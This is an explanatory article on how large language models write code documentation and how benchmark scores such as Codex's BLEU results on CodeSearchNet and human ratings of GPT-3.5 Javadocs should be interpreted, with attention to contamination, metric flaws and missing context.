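# Large language models as code documentation generators: reported capabilities and reliability on open-source projects

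## What code documentation is and how a language model writes it

Code documentation is text that explains software. It ranges from one-line comments on single functions to guides for people who will never open the source code. Most programmers depend on it because they build on libraries (collections of reusable code) that other people wrote, but few enjoy writing it. *The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation* (Geiger, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 GitHub survey in which 93% of open-source contributors called incomplete or outdated documentation a pervasive problem, and 60% said they rarely or never contributed to documentation.

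A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write code documentation in seconds. The output reads fluently whether or not it is correct, so anyone using it on a real project has to work out how far to trust it. That depends partly on the kind of documentation.

### Kinds of documentation and their readers

| Kind | Where it sits | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Inline comment | Inside the code, beside the lines it explains | Programmers who change that code |
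| Docstring (Python) or Javadoc (Java) | In the source file, attached to a function or class, in a set structure | Programmers who call the function |
| Reference page | On a website, one entry per function or class, often built from docstrings | Programmers looking up a detail |
| Repository overview | In a README file or a wiki | Newcomers, contributors, people choosing between libraries |
| User guide | On the project's website, as tutorials and instructions | People with a task to finish |

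Inline comments differ somewhat from other documentation. *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (2012) distinguishes comments in operating-system code, which help people maintain that code and often recount its history, from documentation of an API (application programming interface, the functions and classes that a library offers to outside code). None of the 11 people whom Geiger and colleagues interviewed mentioned source comments as documentation. One interviewee compared tutorials to a book and function-by-function documentation to a dictionary. Small projects combine these kinds of documentation, and another interviewee described his project's README as "a mix of everything".

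*PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), Python's written standard for docstrings, recommends that a function's docstring summarize its behavior and cover its arguments, return values, side effects, exceptions and any restrictions on when to call it. Reference pages list this information under each function or class name. According to Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert, developers rely heavily on reference information and code examples and are less willing to read conceptual text, even though conceptual background affects how efficiently they can use the rest.

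AI agents also read documentation. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *DoGBench* that it may be an agent's only structured source for learning to operate a closed-source product. Two of them work for a company that builds documentation tools and so have an interest in making this point, but the point is hard to dispute.

### What the code contains and what it leaves out

Python's `math.isclose` is small enough to show which parts of its documentation a model could derive from the code and which need some other source. Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, proposed it as a test of whether two numbers are approximately equal. Without error checks and special cases it comes to this:

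```python
def isclose(a, b, rel_tol=1e-9, abs_tol=0.0):
    return abs(a - b) <= max(rel_tol * max(abs(a), abs(b)), abs_tol)
```

The first line gives the parameters, which are two values to compare, a relative tolerance that defaults to one billionth, and an absolute tolerance that defaults to zero. The second gives the return value, which is true if the gap between the values is no larger than the bigger of the two allowances. A careful reader can also work out that swapping `a` and `b` changes nothing, and that with the defaults, no number except zero counts as close to zero, because the relative allowance shrinks along with the number. For example, the gap between 1e-10 and 0 is 1e-10, but the allowance is only 1e-19.

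None of this explains why the function exists. Barker proposed it because programmers often need such a test, it is not trivial to write, and the existing versions were in a unit-testing class or in numpy, a separate library. The code shows the default tolerances but not his reasons for them. He set the relative tolerance to 1e-9 because that is about half the precision of a Python floating-point number, and the absolute tolerance to zero because no single value suits every use and a wrong one could let tests pass that should fail. The code also doesn't show that the function was added in Python 3.5, or when to use a different one. The numpy function of the same name adds its two tolerances together and sets the absolute one to 1e-8 by default, so it treats 1e-10 and 0 as close, while Python's does not. For a programmer switching between the two, this difference is far more useful to know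 than a paraphrase of the formula.

Human-written documentation often does no more than paraphrase the code. The entry for `isclose` in Python's *math* documentation opens with "Return True if the values a and b are close to each other", which a reader could nearly guess from the name. *MESIA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Java comments add to a method's signature, meaning its name, parameters and return type. "Remove a property change listener" adds nothing to a method named `removePropertyChangeListener`. The comment on `markUsed` adds that the method sets an entry's last-used time to the current time in nanoseconds, and seven of its 18 words remain after removing filler words and words from the signature. The full score weights each word by −log *p*, where *p* is the word's share of all the words in the dataset's comments. Words in the signature get zero, and the total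 is divided by the comment's length. About a fifth of the comments scored low. A high score does not mean that a comment contains information a model could not derive from the code, since the detail about nanoseconds is presumably also in the method's body.

Documentation gives reasons much less often than it describes functionality. For *Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation*, Maalej and Robillard (2013) had 17 trained coders rate 5,574 entries from the reference documentation of Java and Microsoft's .NET, with two coders per entry. Among entries for individual methods and fields, 64% in Java and 68% in .NET described functionality, while 5.5% and 4.9% explained purpose or rationale. Uninformative boilerplate appeared in 43% and 51%. The figures are old and come from two very large platforms, but they matter for every later comparison with human text because a model can closely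 match this kind of documentation without giving any reasons.

The reasons behind code are usually recorded elsewhere in the project. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) build descriptions of software features by taking the "what" and the "how" from code changes and dependencies, and the "why" from issues (bug reports and requests) and the messages developers attach to commits (recorded changes to the code). Commits alone may not be enough to recover the reasons. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026), a model listed the classes involved in one restructuring of YARN, a system that manages computer clusters, but missed the locking problem that had prompted the work.

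A model will still offer reasons for a design decision when asked. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to justify architecture decisions and compared their answers with those of human experts. About 27% of the models' reasons matched an expert's (precision), and the models gave 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons (recall). A reason that no expert gave can still be good, so the unmatched reasons aren't necessarily wrong. But a maintainer cannot tell from the text which reasons the developers actually had.

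### From a prompt to a documentation agent

A GPT-style model continues text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. This process doesn't check the generated sentence against what the documented code does when it runs, so accuracy has to come from patterns the model learned in training and from the text in its input.

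The input a language model receives is called the prompt. In *Automatic Code Documentation Generation Using GPT-3*, Khan and Uddin (2022) tested two kinds of prompt on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. (OpenAI now uses the name for a coding agent.) Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction and a function, and one-shot prompts added one worked example. Their sample prompt contains a function that adds two numbers, with the documentation "Adds two numbers.", followed by a function that subtracts, with the documentation left blank. The example shows the model the expected length and format, but almost nothing about subtraction. Khan and Uddin attributed the poorer zero-shot results mostly to the model's failure to find that format on its own.

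Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on many pairs of functions and documentation, after which the prompt no longer needs an example. CodeBERT, one of the older models in Khan and Uddin's comparison, was fine-tuned, whereas Codex received only the prompt.

With any method, the prompt and the reply have to fit together in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) explains that when a file exceeds the window, the model has to comment it in several passes, and information from an earlier function is missing when it reaches a later one. Context windows have grown considerably, and many current models can process a long file whole, but a large repository with its issues and past discussions may still not fit.

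A documentation agent gets around the limit by fetching text as needed. The model outputs a command to search, read or edit files, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens of steps. Some agents write repository-level documentation, which explains how the parts of a whole codebase fit together. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) compares several, including the open-source RepoAgent, DocAgent and CodeWiki and the commercial DeepWiki. Liu and colleagues gave general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, an existing repository and either a code change or a reported gap. The agents could then edit the documentation or leave it unchanged.

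*Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) reviewed 57 papers that four leading software engineering venues published in 2024 and 2025. It found that zero-shot prompting was common and that systems of several cooperating agents had received little attention. Readers should therefore check whether a score for "language models" comes from a single reply or from an agent that could search the project.

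### Benchmarks, reference texts and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare different models. Documentation benchmarks traditionally use functions that already have comments. Researchers remove each comment, have a model write a new one, and compare it with the original, called the reference text. Many of the functions and their comments come from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 dataset built from public repositories. A common metric is BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between two texts.

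The design treats the human comment as correct, though it may not be. Pan and colleagues retrained a model on data with fewer uninformative comments. On methods whose human comments added little, the retrained model's BLEU score fell even though it could write more informative comments.

Another problem is contamination, which means that the model may have had access to the reference text. Open-source documentation is public, so the model may have seen it in training. A good score then partly reflects memory and is weak evidence of how well the model would document unpublished code. The model can also find the reference text during the test. In an early pilot of DoGBench with web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the original pull request (the proposed change as its author submitted it) along with the finished documentation. Liu and colleagues then cut the agents off from the network.

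Exposure in training is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues compared four agents' scores on tasks from before and after the model's training data ended. All four scored slightly lower on the newer tasks, by 0.3 to 3.7 points out of 100. For one agent, however, the data are consistent with anything from a 13-point drop to a 5-point gain, so the comparison does not settle much.

A mature project is an actively maintained open-source project with documentation that people have already written and reviewed. Documenting one also differs from documenting isolated functions. A function in a dataset usually comes without its callers or its history. Wang and colleagues criticize early methods for summarizing snippets one at a time and ignoring how the pieces interact, which produced fragmented documentation. A mature project gives a model more context, but also more existing documentation that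 it could damage. Terms are already settled, several pages may cover the same feature, and many code changes call for abstention, that is, leaving the documentation unchanged.

### The qualities to judge

In *A Second Set of Eyes*, Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 technical writers about how they review documentation. The writers repeatedly raised concerns about accuracy, completeness, language, structure, consistency, findability and usability. For generated text, these seven concerns can be reduced fairly well to four qualities, and different people are equipped to check each one.

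Accuracy means that the statements are true of the software. Documentation that gave the default relative tolerance of `isclose` as 1e-5 would contain a technical inaccuracy, which is a false statement about something that exists. Documentation that described a `percent` option would contain fabricated content, because there is no such option. People make these mistakes too. Barker's own proposal gives `tol=0.05` as the argument for a tolerance of 5%, although the parameter is `rel_tol`. In the review process that Bhat and colleagues describe, the developers who wrote the feature are mainly responsible for catching such errors. Incorrect documentation may do more harm than missing documentation. *Reversa* (2026) cites experiments by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation impaired language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so.

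Completeness depends on what the reader needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a change to Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters, that lets one settings file hold several documents. Complete documentation of this change has to explain the order in which Helm processes the documents, which value takes precedence when they conflict, and how nested settings merge. For APIs, 71% of the studies in *What should I document?* (2019) recommend code snippets and 57% recommend step-by-step tutorials. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) leaves accuracy and completeness out of its framework for assessing documents because nobody can check either from the document alone, however well written it is.

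Documentation is useful if readers can do what they came to do. Writers seldom find this out directly, and 17 of the 31 writers told Bhat and colleagues that users provide no clear signal of quality. Thirteen described using play testing instead, in which someone who had no part in writing the instructions follows them from start to finish. This exposes steps and prerequisites that an expert forgets to mention.

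The last quality is fit with the project's conventions. *PEP 257* calls for commands such as "Return the pathname" and advises against "Returns the pathname". Red Hat's writers follow IBM's style guide plus a supplement of their own. Other conventions govern where the text goes. Many projects build their reference pages automatically from the source, so a correction that an agent makes directly on such a page disappears at the next build.

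## Reading a benchmark score, with GPT-3 as the example

In 2022, Khan and Uddin reported that Codex achieved an average BLEU score of 20.63 on code documentation in six programming languages, 11.2% better than the best earlier model. To interpret these numbers, readers need to know which functions Codex documented, what human text served as the reference, what the prompt contained, and how BLEU treats vague or wrong statements. Newer models have long since surpassed Codex, but researchers were still publishing scores of this kind in 2026, and readers can interpret them in the same way.

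### The functions and their reference texts

The functions came from CodeSearchNet, which researchers at GitHub and Microsoft originally built to train search engines that find code from a description in ordinary English (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *CodeSearchNet Challenge*). Having experts write enough descriptions would have cost too much, so the researchers used existing documentation and called the result "a proxy dataset of lower quality". They collected 6.5 million functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby from public GitHub repositories that at least one other project used. About 2.3 million of the functions had documentation, which the researchers paired with the code.

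Husain and colleagues kept only the first full paragraph of each piece of documentation, partly to make it about as long as a search query and partly to remove detailed discussion of arguments and return values. That suits search, but arguments and return values are much of what a docstring should cover under *PEP 257*. Under this rule, the entry for `isclose` in Python's documentation would keep only its opening sentence about two values being close and lose the explanation of the tolerances. A model that explained the tolerances would then probably score lower than one that left them out.

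The team also dropped documentation of fewer than three tokens, functions of fewer than three lines, test functions, constructors and standard methods such as Java's `toString`. Where several functions were nearly identical, they kept one.

Khan and Uddin applied four filters, which match those in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for models that work with code. They removed a function in any of these cases:

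- A parser could not process the code.
- The documentation had fewer than 3 or more than 256 tokens.
- The documentation contained special tokens, such as links or image tags.
- The documentation was not in English.

They also removed comments from the code so that Codex could not copy them. The resulting test set had 52,561 functions, ranging from 1,261 in Ruby to 14,918 in Python.

None of these filters checks whether a comment is true. Husain and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how accurately the documentation described the code, and that some of it was outdated. *Are We Building on the Rock?* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used an automatic cleaning tool to look for more obvious faults, and the tool flagged 37.2% of the Java pairs in CodeSearchNet. Leftover tags or web addresses appeared in 24.4% of the comments. One reference text reads "p builds the jaspic application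 context p", where each stray "p" is left from a paragraph tag. Another 7.8% contained only part of a sentence, and a further 7.8% had text in other languages. From one comment that mixed Chinese and English, the dataset keeps only "jsonarray bean list arraylist", which a model could not produce from the code and which would not help a reader.

These rates are for the full set of 496,688 Java pairs. The version with the four extra filters has 181,061, so the share of faulty comments in Khan and Uddin's sample may well be lower. Removing noisy pairs from the training data raised three older models' BLEU scores on clean Java functions from 3.42 to 4.96, from 3.02 to 3.87 and from 2.64 to 4.56. These scores use a version of BLEU that gives much lower numbers than Khan and Uddin's. Models trained on the uncleaned data had learned to insert stray words such as "em", the name of a tag for emphasis.

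Duplication within the dataset is less of a problem. The cleaning tool found almost no exact duplicates in the Java part of CodeSearchNet, compared with 18.4% in TL-CodeSum, another Java dataset.

### The experiment and its results

Khan and Uddin randomly selected 1,000 test functions in each language. They set Codex's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it mostly chose likely tokens. For the one-shot prompts, they took one random function and its documentation from the training data in the same language. They didn't try other examples and noted that a different one might have changed the results.

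They compared Codex with models that other researchers had trained on CodeSearchNet's examples. Seq2Seq is an older design from machine translation. CodeBERT, PLBART and CoTexT had general training on code or text before fine-tuning, and REDCODER gives PLBART comments on similar code as extra input. *CoTexT* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2021) had reported the best earlier average. The table gives BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For CoTexT's average and each of REDCODER's scores, it shows the better result from two versions of the model.

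| Language | Codex, one-shot | Codex, zero-shot | REDCODER | CoTexT | PLBART | CodeBERT | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 20.94 | 15.80 | – | 18.86 | 18.91 | 18.07 | 13.98 |
| Java | 22.81 | 13.59 | 22.95 | 19.06 | 18.45 | 17.65 | 15.09 |
| JavaScript | 16.58 | 9.83 | – | 14.96 | 15.56 | 14.90 | 10.21 |
| PHP | 25.13 | 13.32 | – | 24.58 | 23.58 | 25.16 | 21.08 |
| Python | 22.28 | 18.93 | 21.01 | 19.73 | 19.30 | 19.06 | 15.93 |
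| Ruby | 16.04 | 5.41 | – | 14.02 | 14.11 | 12.16 | 9.64 |
| Average | 20.63 | 12.81 | – | 18.55 | 18.32 | 17.83 | 14.32 |

The 11.2% improvement is relative. Codex's average is 2.08 points higher than CoTexT's 18.55, which is much smaller than an 11.2-point gain on the 100-point scale. The gain ranges from 3.75 points in Java to 0.55 in PHP. With one example, Codex had the best score in four languages, while REDCODER was slightly ahead in Java and CodeBERT in PHP.

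It is unclear whether people would notice Codex's 2.08-point lead. *Automatic Semantic Augmentation of Language Model Prompts (for Code Summarization)* (2023) cites research with human raters suggesting that gains of 2 points or more are more likely to correspond to improvements people perceive, and Codex's lead is just above that threshold.

### How BLEU turns a comment into a number

BLEU compares word sequences of one to four words, called n-grams. For each length *n*, the precision *p*ₙ is the number of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference text, divided by the number of n-grams in the generated text. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it appears in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

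BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The penalty prevents a model from scoring well with one or two safe words. It equals 1 if the generated text is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the generated text. For example, an 8-word comment with a 12-word reference loses about 39% of its score.

One of Khan and Uddin's printed examples is a Python function named `check_for_file`. The reference text is "Check if a file exists on Azure Data Lake", and Codex wrote "Check if a file exists on the remote machine". Both have nine words, so there is no brevity penalty. Ignoring punctuation, the counts are:

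| Sequence length | In Codex's text | Also in the reference | Precision | Smoothed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 6 | 6/9 | 6/9 |
| 2 words | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 6/9 |
| 3 words | 7 | 4 | 4/7 | 5/8 |
| 4 words | 6 | 3 | 3/6 | 4/7 |

Multiplying the unsmoothed precisions gives 0.119, and the fourth root of that is about 0.59, or 59 on the 100-point scale.

The last column uses smoothing because short comments often share no four-word sequence with their references, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes several smoothing methods. A common one adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for sequences of two or more words, which gives this comment a score of about 0.63. Khan and Uddin used smoothed BLEU, as CodeBERT's developers and others had.

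That score is three times Codex's average, but the comment leaves out the one specific fact in the reference, that the file is in Azure Data Lake, a Microsoft storage service. A programmer who needs to check for a file there would not learn from "the remote machine" that this is the right function. The six words that match the reference add very little to the function's name.

Codex may have had no way to know about Azure, because the prompt contained only the function, and the function's name and parameters do not mention it. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that many functions in CodeSearchNet depend on code outside the snippet, so nobody can tell from the snippet alone what they do. In such cases, a low score may reflect the missing context more than the model's ability, while the high score in this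 example does not show the problem.

Correct comments can score much lower. For a PHP function, the reference is "Convert base 256 number to decimal number", and Codex wrote "Converts a base 256 number to a base 10 number". The two mean the same thing, and Khan and Uddin thought Codex's wording was easier to understand, but its smoothed score is only about 0.36.

Adding useful information can also lower the score. The reference for a Ruby function is "Remove the file at the given path." Codex's first sentence, "Removes the file located at the given path", would score about 0.51 by itself. Codex then correctly added that nothing happens if the path doesn't exist. A maintainer would probably prefer the longer version, but the ten extra words lower the score to about 0.21, a third of what the Azure comment gets.

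### What a score of 20 amounts to

*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* reproduces a Google guide to BLEU scores for translation, which describes text scoring 20 to 29 as having a clear gist but significant grammatical errors. That description doesn't fit Codex's printed examples, which are short and grammatical. A scale for translated sentences is a poor guide to code comments, which have their own stock phrases and can describe the same function in many ways.

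Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) worked out a more useful scale in *Code to Comment "Translation"*. They took Java methods from 1,000 large GitHub projects and scored one method's human-written comment as if a model had generated it for another method. The average score was around 3 for methods in different projects and, with the common smoothing method described above, 21.34 for two random methods in the same class. Codex scored 22.81 in Java.

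The comparison shows that a score in the low twenties is possible with comments about the wrong methods. Comments repeat phrases such as "returns true if" and "creates a new", and a model can raise its score by getting these right without describing the particular function. The data are different, so the comparison does not show that Codex was barely better than copying a neighboring comment. Judging by its printed examples, Codex was a good deal better.

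Gros and colleagues also took 40 pairs of matching functions from different libraries and scored the two descriptions in each pair against each other. The average was about 32, though this is a rough figure because the descriptions were shorter than in the other comparisons. Because two people describing equivalent functions reach only about 32, a score of 20.63 does not mean "about 21% correct".

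The score also depends on the version of BLEU. On the same 5,000 pairs from within classes, seven versions gave averages from 21.2 to 24.8, a spread larger than Codex's lead over CoTexT. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, one model's scores on a single dataset ranged from 12.14 to 40.18 across versions, and a bug in a widely used package could push scores above 700%. Khan and Uddin chose their metric to match earlier work, so the choice of version probably doesn't explain Codex's lead. But their 20.63 can't be meaningfully compared with a score from a paper that calculated BLEU differently.

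### Other explanations for the lead

The zero-shot result is the best evidence that BLEU depends heavily on format. Adding one unrelated function and its comment to the prompt raised Codex's average by 7.82 points, almost four times its lead over CoTexT, and tripled its Ruby score. The example mainly supplied the format. Without the example, Codex would have come last in the table, behind Seq2Seq.

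Later models had the same difficulty. *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT* (2023) asked ChatGPT for a one-sentence comment on every Python test function in the dataset. Its BLEU score was 10.28, compared with 20.0 for CodeT5, a smaller fine-tuned model. The two were about equal on METEOR, another measure of overlap. In *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026), asking for a shorter response improved every model's score on every metric. Asking for brevity doesn't improve a model's understanding of the code, though shorter comments may suit some projects better.

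Fine-tuned models learn the format from thousands of examples. Phan and colleagues found that T5, which was first trained on general text instead of code, averaged 18.35 after fine-tuning. CoTexT, a version of T5 with additional training on code, scored only 0.20 points higher. Fine-tuning on CodeSearchNet teaches a model about code as well as format, so this is weaker evidence than Codex's zero-shot score, but it suggests that a high score requires less specialized knowledge of code than one might expect.

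Codex and the earlier models also documented different numbers of functions. OpenAI limited and charged for access to Codex, so Khan and Uddin tested it on 6,000 functions in total. The earlier models' scores came from the full test sets. Phan and colleagues list those sets at full size and took their comparison scores from CodeXGLUE's public leaderboard. Khan and Uddin's paper reports the same scores.

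Khan and Uddin justified their sample size by calculating that 375 functions would give a 5% margin of error. That calculation applies to percentages, such as the share of comments with an error, not to an average BLEU score. Sampling error is still unlikely to explain the overall lead. Because each comment's score has to fall between 0 and 100, a sample of 1,000 random functions per language gives a 95% margin of error of at most about one point for Codex's overall average. The margin within a single language is wider, so the gaps of 0.14 points in Java and 0.03 in PHP are meaningless.

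A fine-tuned model soon matched Codex's average of 20.63 on the full test sets. *CodeGeeX* (2023) reports that score for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Contamination is harder to dismiss, because Codex had trained on billions of lines of public code from GitHub. CodeSearchNet comes from the same source, so Codex had probably seen many of the test functions along with their comments. The fine-tuned models had some protection, because CodeSearchNet puts all the functions from one repository in either the training data or the test data. But neither that split nor the removal of duplicates from CodeSearchNet removes copies from Codex's own training data.

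In one of Khan and Uddin's examples, Codex appears to have reproduced a memorized comment. For a Java function that loads an icon, it produced "Returns an ImageIcon, or null if the path was invalid", which matches the reference word for word. The function's error message is "Couldn't find file", so "the path was invalid" is not the obvious wording. One example cannot show how common memorization was, and Khan and Uddin did not test for it.

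A little evidence points the other way. A version of CoTexT with extra training on GitHub code averaged 18.00, lower than the version without that training. But CoTexT has only 220 million parameters, and a much larger model may memorize more of its training data.

### What the qualitative analysis measured

Khan and Uddin supplemented BLEU with what they called qualitative analyses. These were three automatic statistics, plus a few printed examples:

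| Measure | Codex | Human reference texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 8 | 12 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 5.97 | 6.77 |
| TF-IDF total | 1.94 | 2.28 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. TF-IDF gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the others. Khan and Uddin added up the weights in each comment to estimate how informative it was. They concluded that Codex's documentation was close to the human documentation on these measures.

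Codex's comments were a third shorter, which is arguably not very close. The main limitation, though, is that none of the measures involves the code. If Codex had named the wrong storage service instead of Azure Data Lake, the comment's length, reading level and word rarity would have been about the same. Nobody rated the comments for accuracy or usefulness. The paper does identify extra information in the Ruby comment as correct, but an error rate can't be estimated from a few chosen examples.

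The experiment shows only that a general code model, given one example, could write short comments that resembled the first paragraphs of existing documentation about as closely as specially trained models' comments did, or slightly more closely. It does not show how many of the comments were true. Still, removing the need to fine-tune a model for each task was an advance in 2022.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

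CodeSearchNet is still in use. Radosky and Polasek list it among the most established datasets for summarizing code, and *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) calls it "a de facto resource for code-to-text experiments". *Energy-Conscious LLM Decoding* (2025), which studies how text generation settings affect power use, measures quality with smoothed BLEU on CodeXGLUE's version of the task. An old dataset makes it easy to compare results over time, but newer models have had more opportunities to see its contents during training.

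Some recent work uses CodeSearchNet to find out what models rely on. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found that models relied on informative function names and comments and showed no deep understanding of code structure. Shen and colleagues later tested this reliance by replacing function and variable names without changing what the code did. They used similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or names from an unrelated function.

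Performance generally fell as the names became less informative, and the models often described what the misleading names suggested. Changing the prompts and fine-tuning the models did not remove the problem. The large models in the study, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Mature projects usually have good names, which should help a model document them. The risk is greater for functions whose names no longer match the code, and readers need accurate documentation most for those functions.

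Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced both the dataset and the metric in *TREAT*. They collected new pairs of functions and docstrings from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, and used GPT-4o to grade the generated summaries. GPT-5 scored 98.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 71.2%. These percentages and BLEU scores are on unrelated scales, so the difference between Codex's 20.63 and GPT-5's 98.4% does not measure how much generated documentation improved.

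## Regenerating documentation that mature projects already have

CodeSearchNet mixes well-kept projects with neglected ones and shortens their comments, so having a model rewrite complete comments from well-kept projects is a more direct test for mature projects.

Guelman, Xavier and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, regenerate 23,850 Javadocs from three Java projects. Two of the researchers rated 709 of the results and judged that 69.7% were equivalent to the original or needed only minor changes. They later redid the study with a smaller, more selective sample and two additional, newer models, and published the revised version in 2026. Guelman's master's thesis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Code Comment Generation* (2025), reports the same new results. The original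 and revised studies reach rather different results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same question.

### How the comparison worked

The projects were Spring Framework, which many companies use to build Java web applications; Spring Boot, which makes Spring applications quicker to set up; and Guava, Google's general-purpose Java library. Each has more than 50,000 stars on GitHub. The researchers checked the original Javadocs for the 2026 version and had to replace only 6% as inaccurate.

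The prompt contained an instruction, one worked example and the code of a single method or class, without imports or surrounding code. The researchers had also tried prompts with no example, which worked less well, and prompts with several, which brought no significant gain. Khan and Uddin had likewise found that Codex needed one example.

The two raters scored each generated Javadoc separately, using the original as the yardstick, and then settled their disagreements in discussion. The 2024 ratings came out as follows:

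| Rating | Meaning | Share of the 709 Javadocs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Equivalent to the original | 45.7% |
| 3 | Needs minor changes to be equivalent | 24.0% |
| 2 | Needs major changes | 21.2% |
| 1 | Not equivalent | 9.2% |

The raters also considered 22.4% of the Javadocs better than the originals. These Javadocs are already counted in the four rows, which cover the whole sample. In the 2026 abstract, the 27.7% listed as superior are likewise part of the 58.8% listed as equivalent, so it is easy to count them twice and get a total of 86.5%.

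At the rates in the bottom two rows, a project that accepted all 23,850 Javadocs without review would publish more than 7,000 that needed major changes or were wrong.

### What the model left out

Guelman and colleagues print one example for each rating, plus one for the "better" group, and these are more informative than the percentages.

The example rated 4 is a Spring method that registers an interceptor, which is code that runs during a web request. The model wrote "with a given key" where the original Javadoc has "under the given key", and the rest is nearly the same. But the original is boilerplate with very little information to lose (it describes its first parameter, `key`, as "the key"), so an equivalent comment is boilerplate too.

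The example with a rating of 3 is a Guava method that reverses an array. The original documentation describes the method as equivalent to a call to Java's standard library but probably faster, and dates it to version 23.1. The model wrote only that the method reverses the array's elements. The raters called the omissions minor. That seems lenient, because the speed is presumably why the method exists, and the sentence about it was the only one a programmer could not have guessed.

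More is missing from the example rated 2, a Spring method that sets how long to wait before shutting down resources. The model wrote "Set the duration of the quiet period before shutdown" and an equally short line on the parameter. The original documentation also explains that any task arriving during the quiet period is guaranteed to be accepted and restarts the countdown. It includes the default of two seconds, the system property that overrides it, a reference to a related timeout setting and the version that introduced the method.

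A method like this probably does little more than store a number. If so, the default, the override and the rule about new tasks are all in code that the prompt left out, and no model could have supplied them without already knowing Spring, so the rating reflects the prompt as much as the model. Short methods give a model less information, and the 2026 version contains weak evidence that this affects ratings more widely. Ratings rose slightly with the size and complexity of the code and with the number of other classes it used, although none of the correlations exceeded 0.30.

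The example with a rating of 1 is a method on a Guava map that does not allow changes. In the original documentation, the method is "Guaranteed to throw an exception and leave the map unmodified". The model wrote that the method replaces all the entries in the map and always throws an exception, which cannot both be true. The first claim is a technical inaccuracy that presumably came from the method's name. The model was right about the exception and also noted that the method never uses its parameter, so a reader might work out the truth from the whole comment, but not from the opening words alone.

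The example from the "better" group is a Guava class that collects objects to close at the end of a series of operations. Both comments explain this. The model added that the permitted objects differ between Guava's standard and Android editions, advised care with older Android versions, and ended by saying that "the method" is compatible with both editions. A model could hardly infer any of that from code alone, and a comment on a class has no reason to mention "the method". The added text probably came from the comment on one of the class's methods, which would have been in the prompt. If so, the raters credited the model with new information when it had only reused existing human documentation.

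### BLEU and the raters disagree

In the 2024 version, the median BLEU score was higher for method comments (28.20) than for class comments (20.93), but the two human raters preferred the class comments.

BLEU and the ratings agreed little more on individual comments. Their Spearman's correlation was 0.25, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). It fell to 0.08 when the "better" comments counted as a separate top group. One comment with the top rating had a BLEU score of 7.21.

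In the 2026 version the correlation was −0.28, so comments with higher BLEU scores tended to get lower ratings. This is probably because the raters rewarded useful additions, which lower a BLEU score. Two other overlap measures correlated positively with the ratings. METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, reached 0.30. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, reached 0.49.

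In the 2026 version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had the highest median BLEU score at 28.97, followed by GPT-4o at 26.28 and DeepSeek-V3 at 25. ROUGE-L and METEOR ranked the three in the opposite order. Guelman and colleagues concluded from ROUGE-L and METEOR that the newer models write better comments, and they treat the human ratings of GPT-3.5 as a lower bound. They may well be right, but they also concluded that none of these measures can replace human judgment, and nobody rated the newer models' comments.

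### Why 28.20 is not progress on Codex's 22.81

The median of 28.20 for Java methods and Codex's Java score of 22.81 do not show that models improved by five points in two years. Codex's score is an average, not a median, and the two figures come from different methods with different reference texts.

Codex was scored only on first paragraphs, while Guelman and colleagues compared whole Javadocs, including the tagged lines for parameters and return values. Those lines follow a template and often repeat the opening sentence, in which case a model that gets the sentence right gets credit for it twice. For example, one Javadoc in the dataset from *Automated and Context-Aware Code Documentation Leveraging Advanced LLMs* (Sarker and Ifty, 2025) describes a method as getting the ID of the bot that a role belongs to, if present, and then gives the return value in almost the same words.

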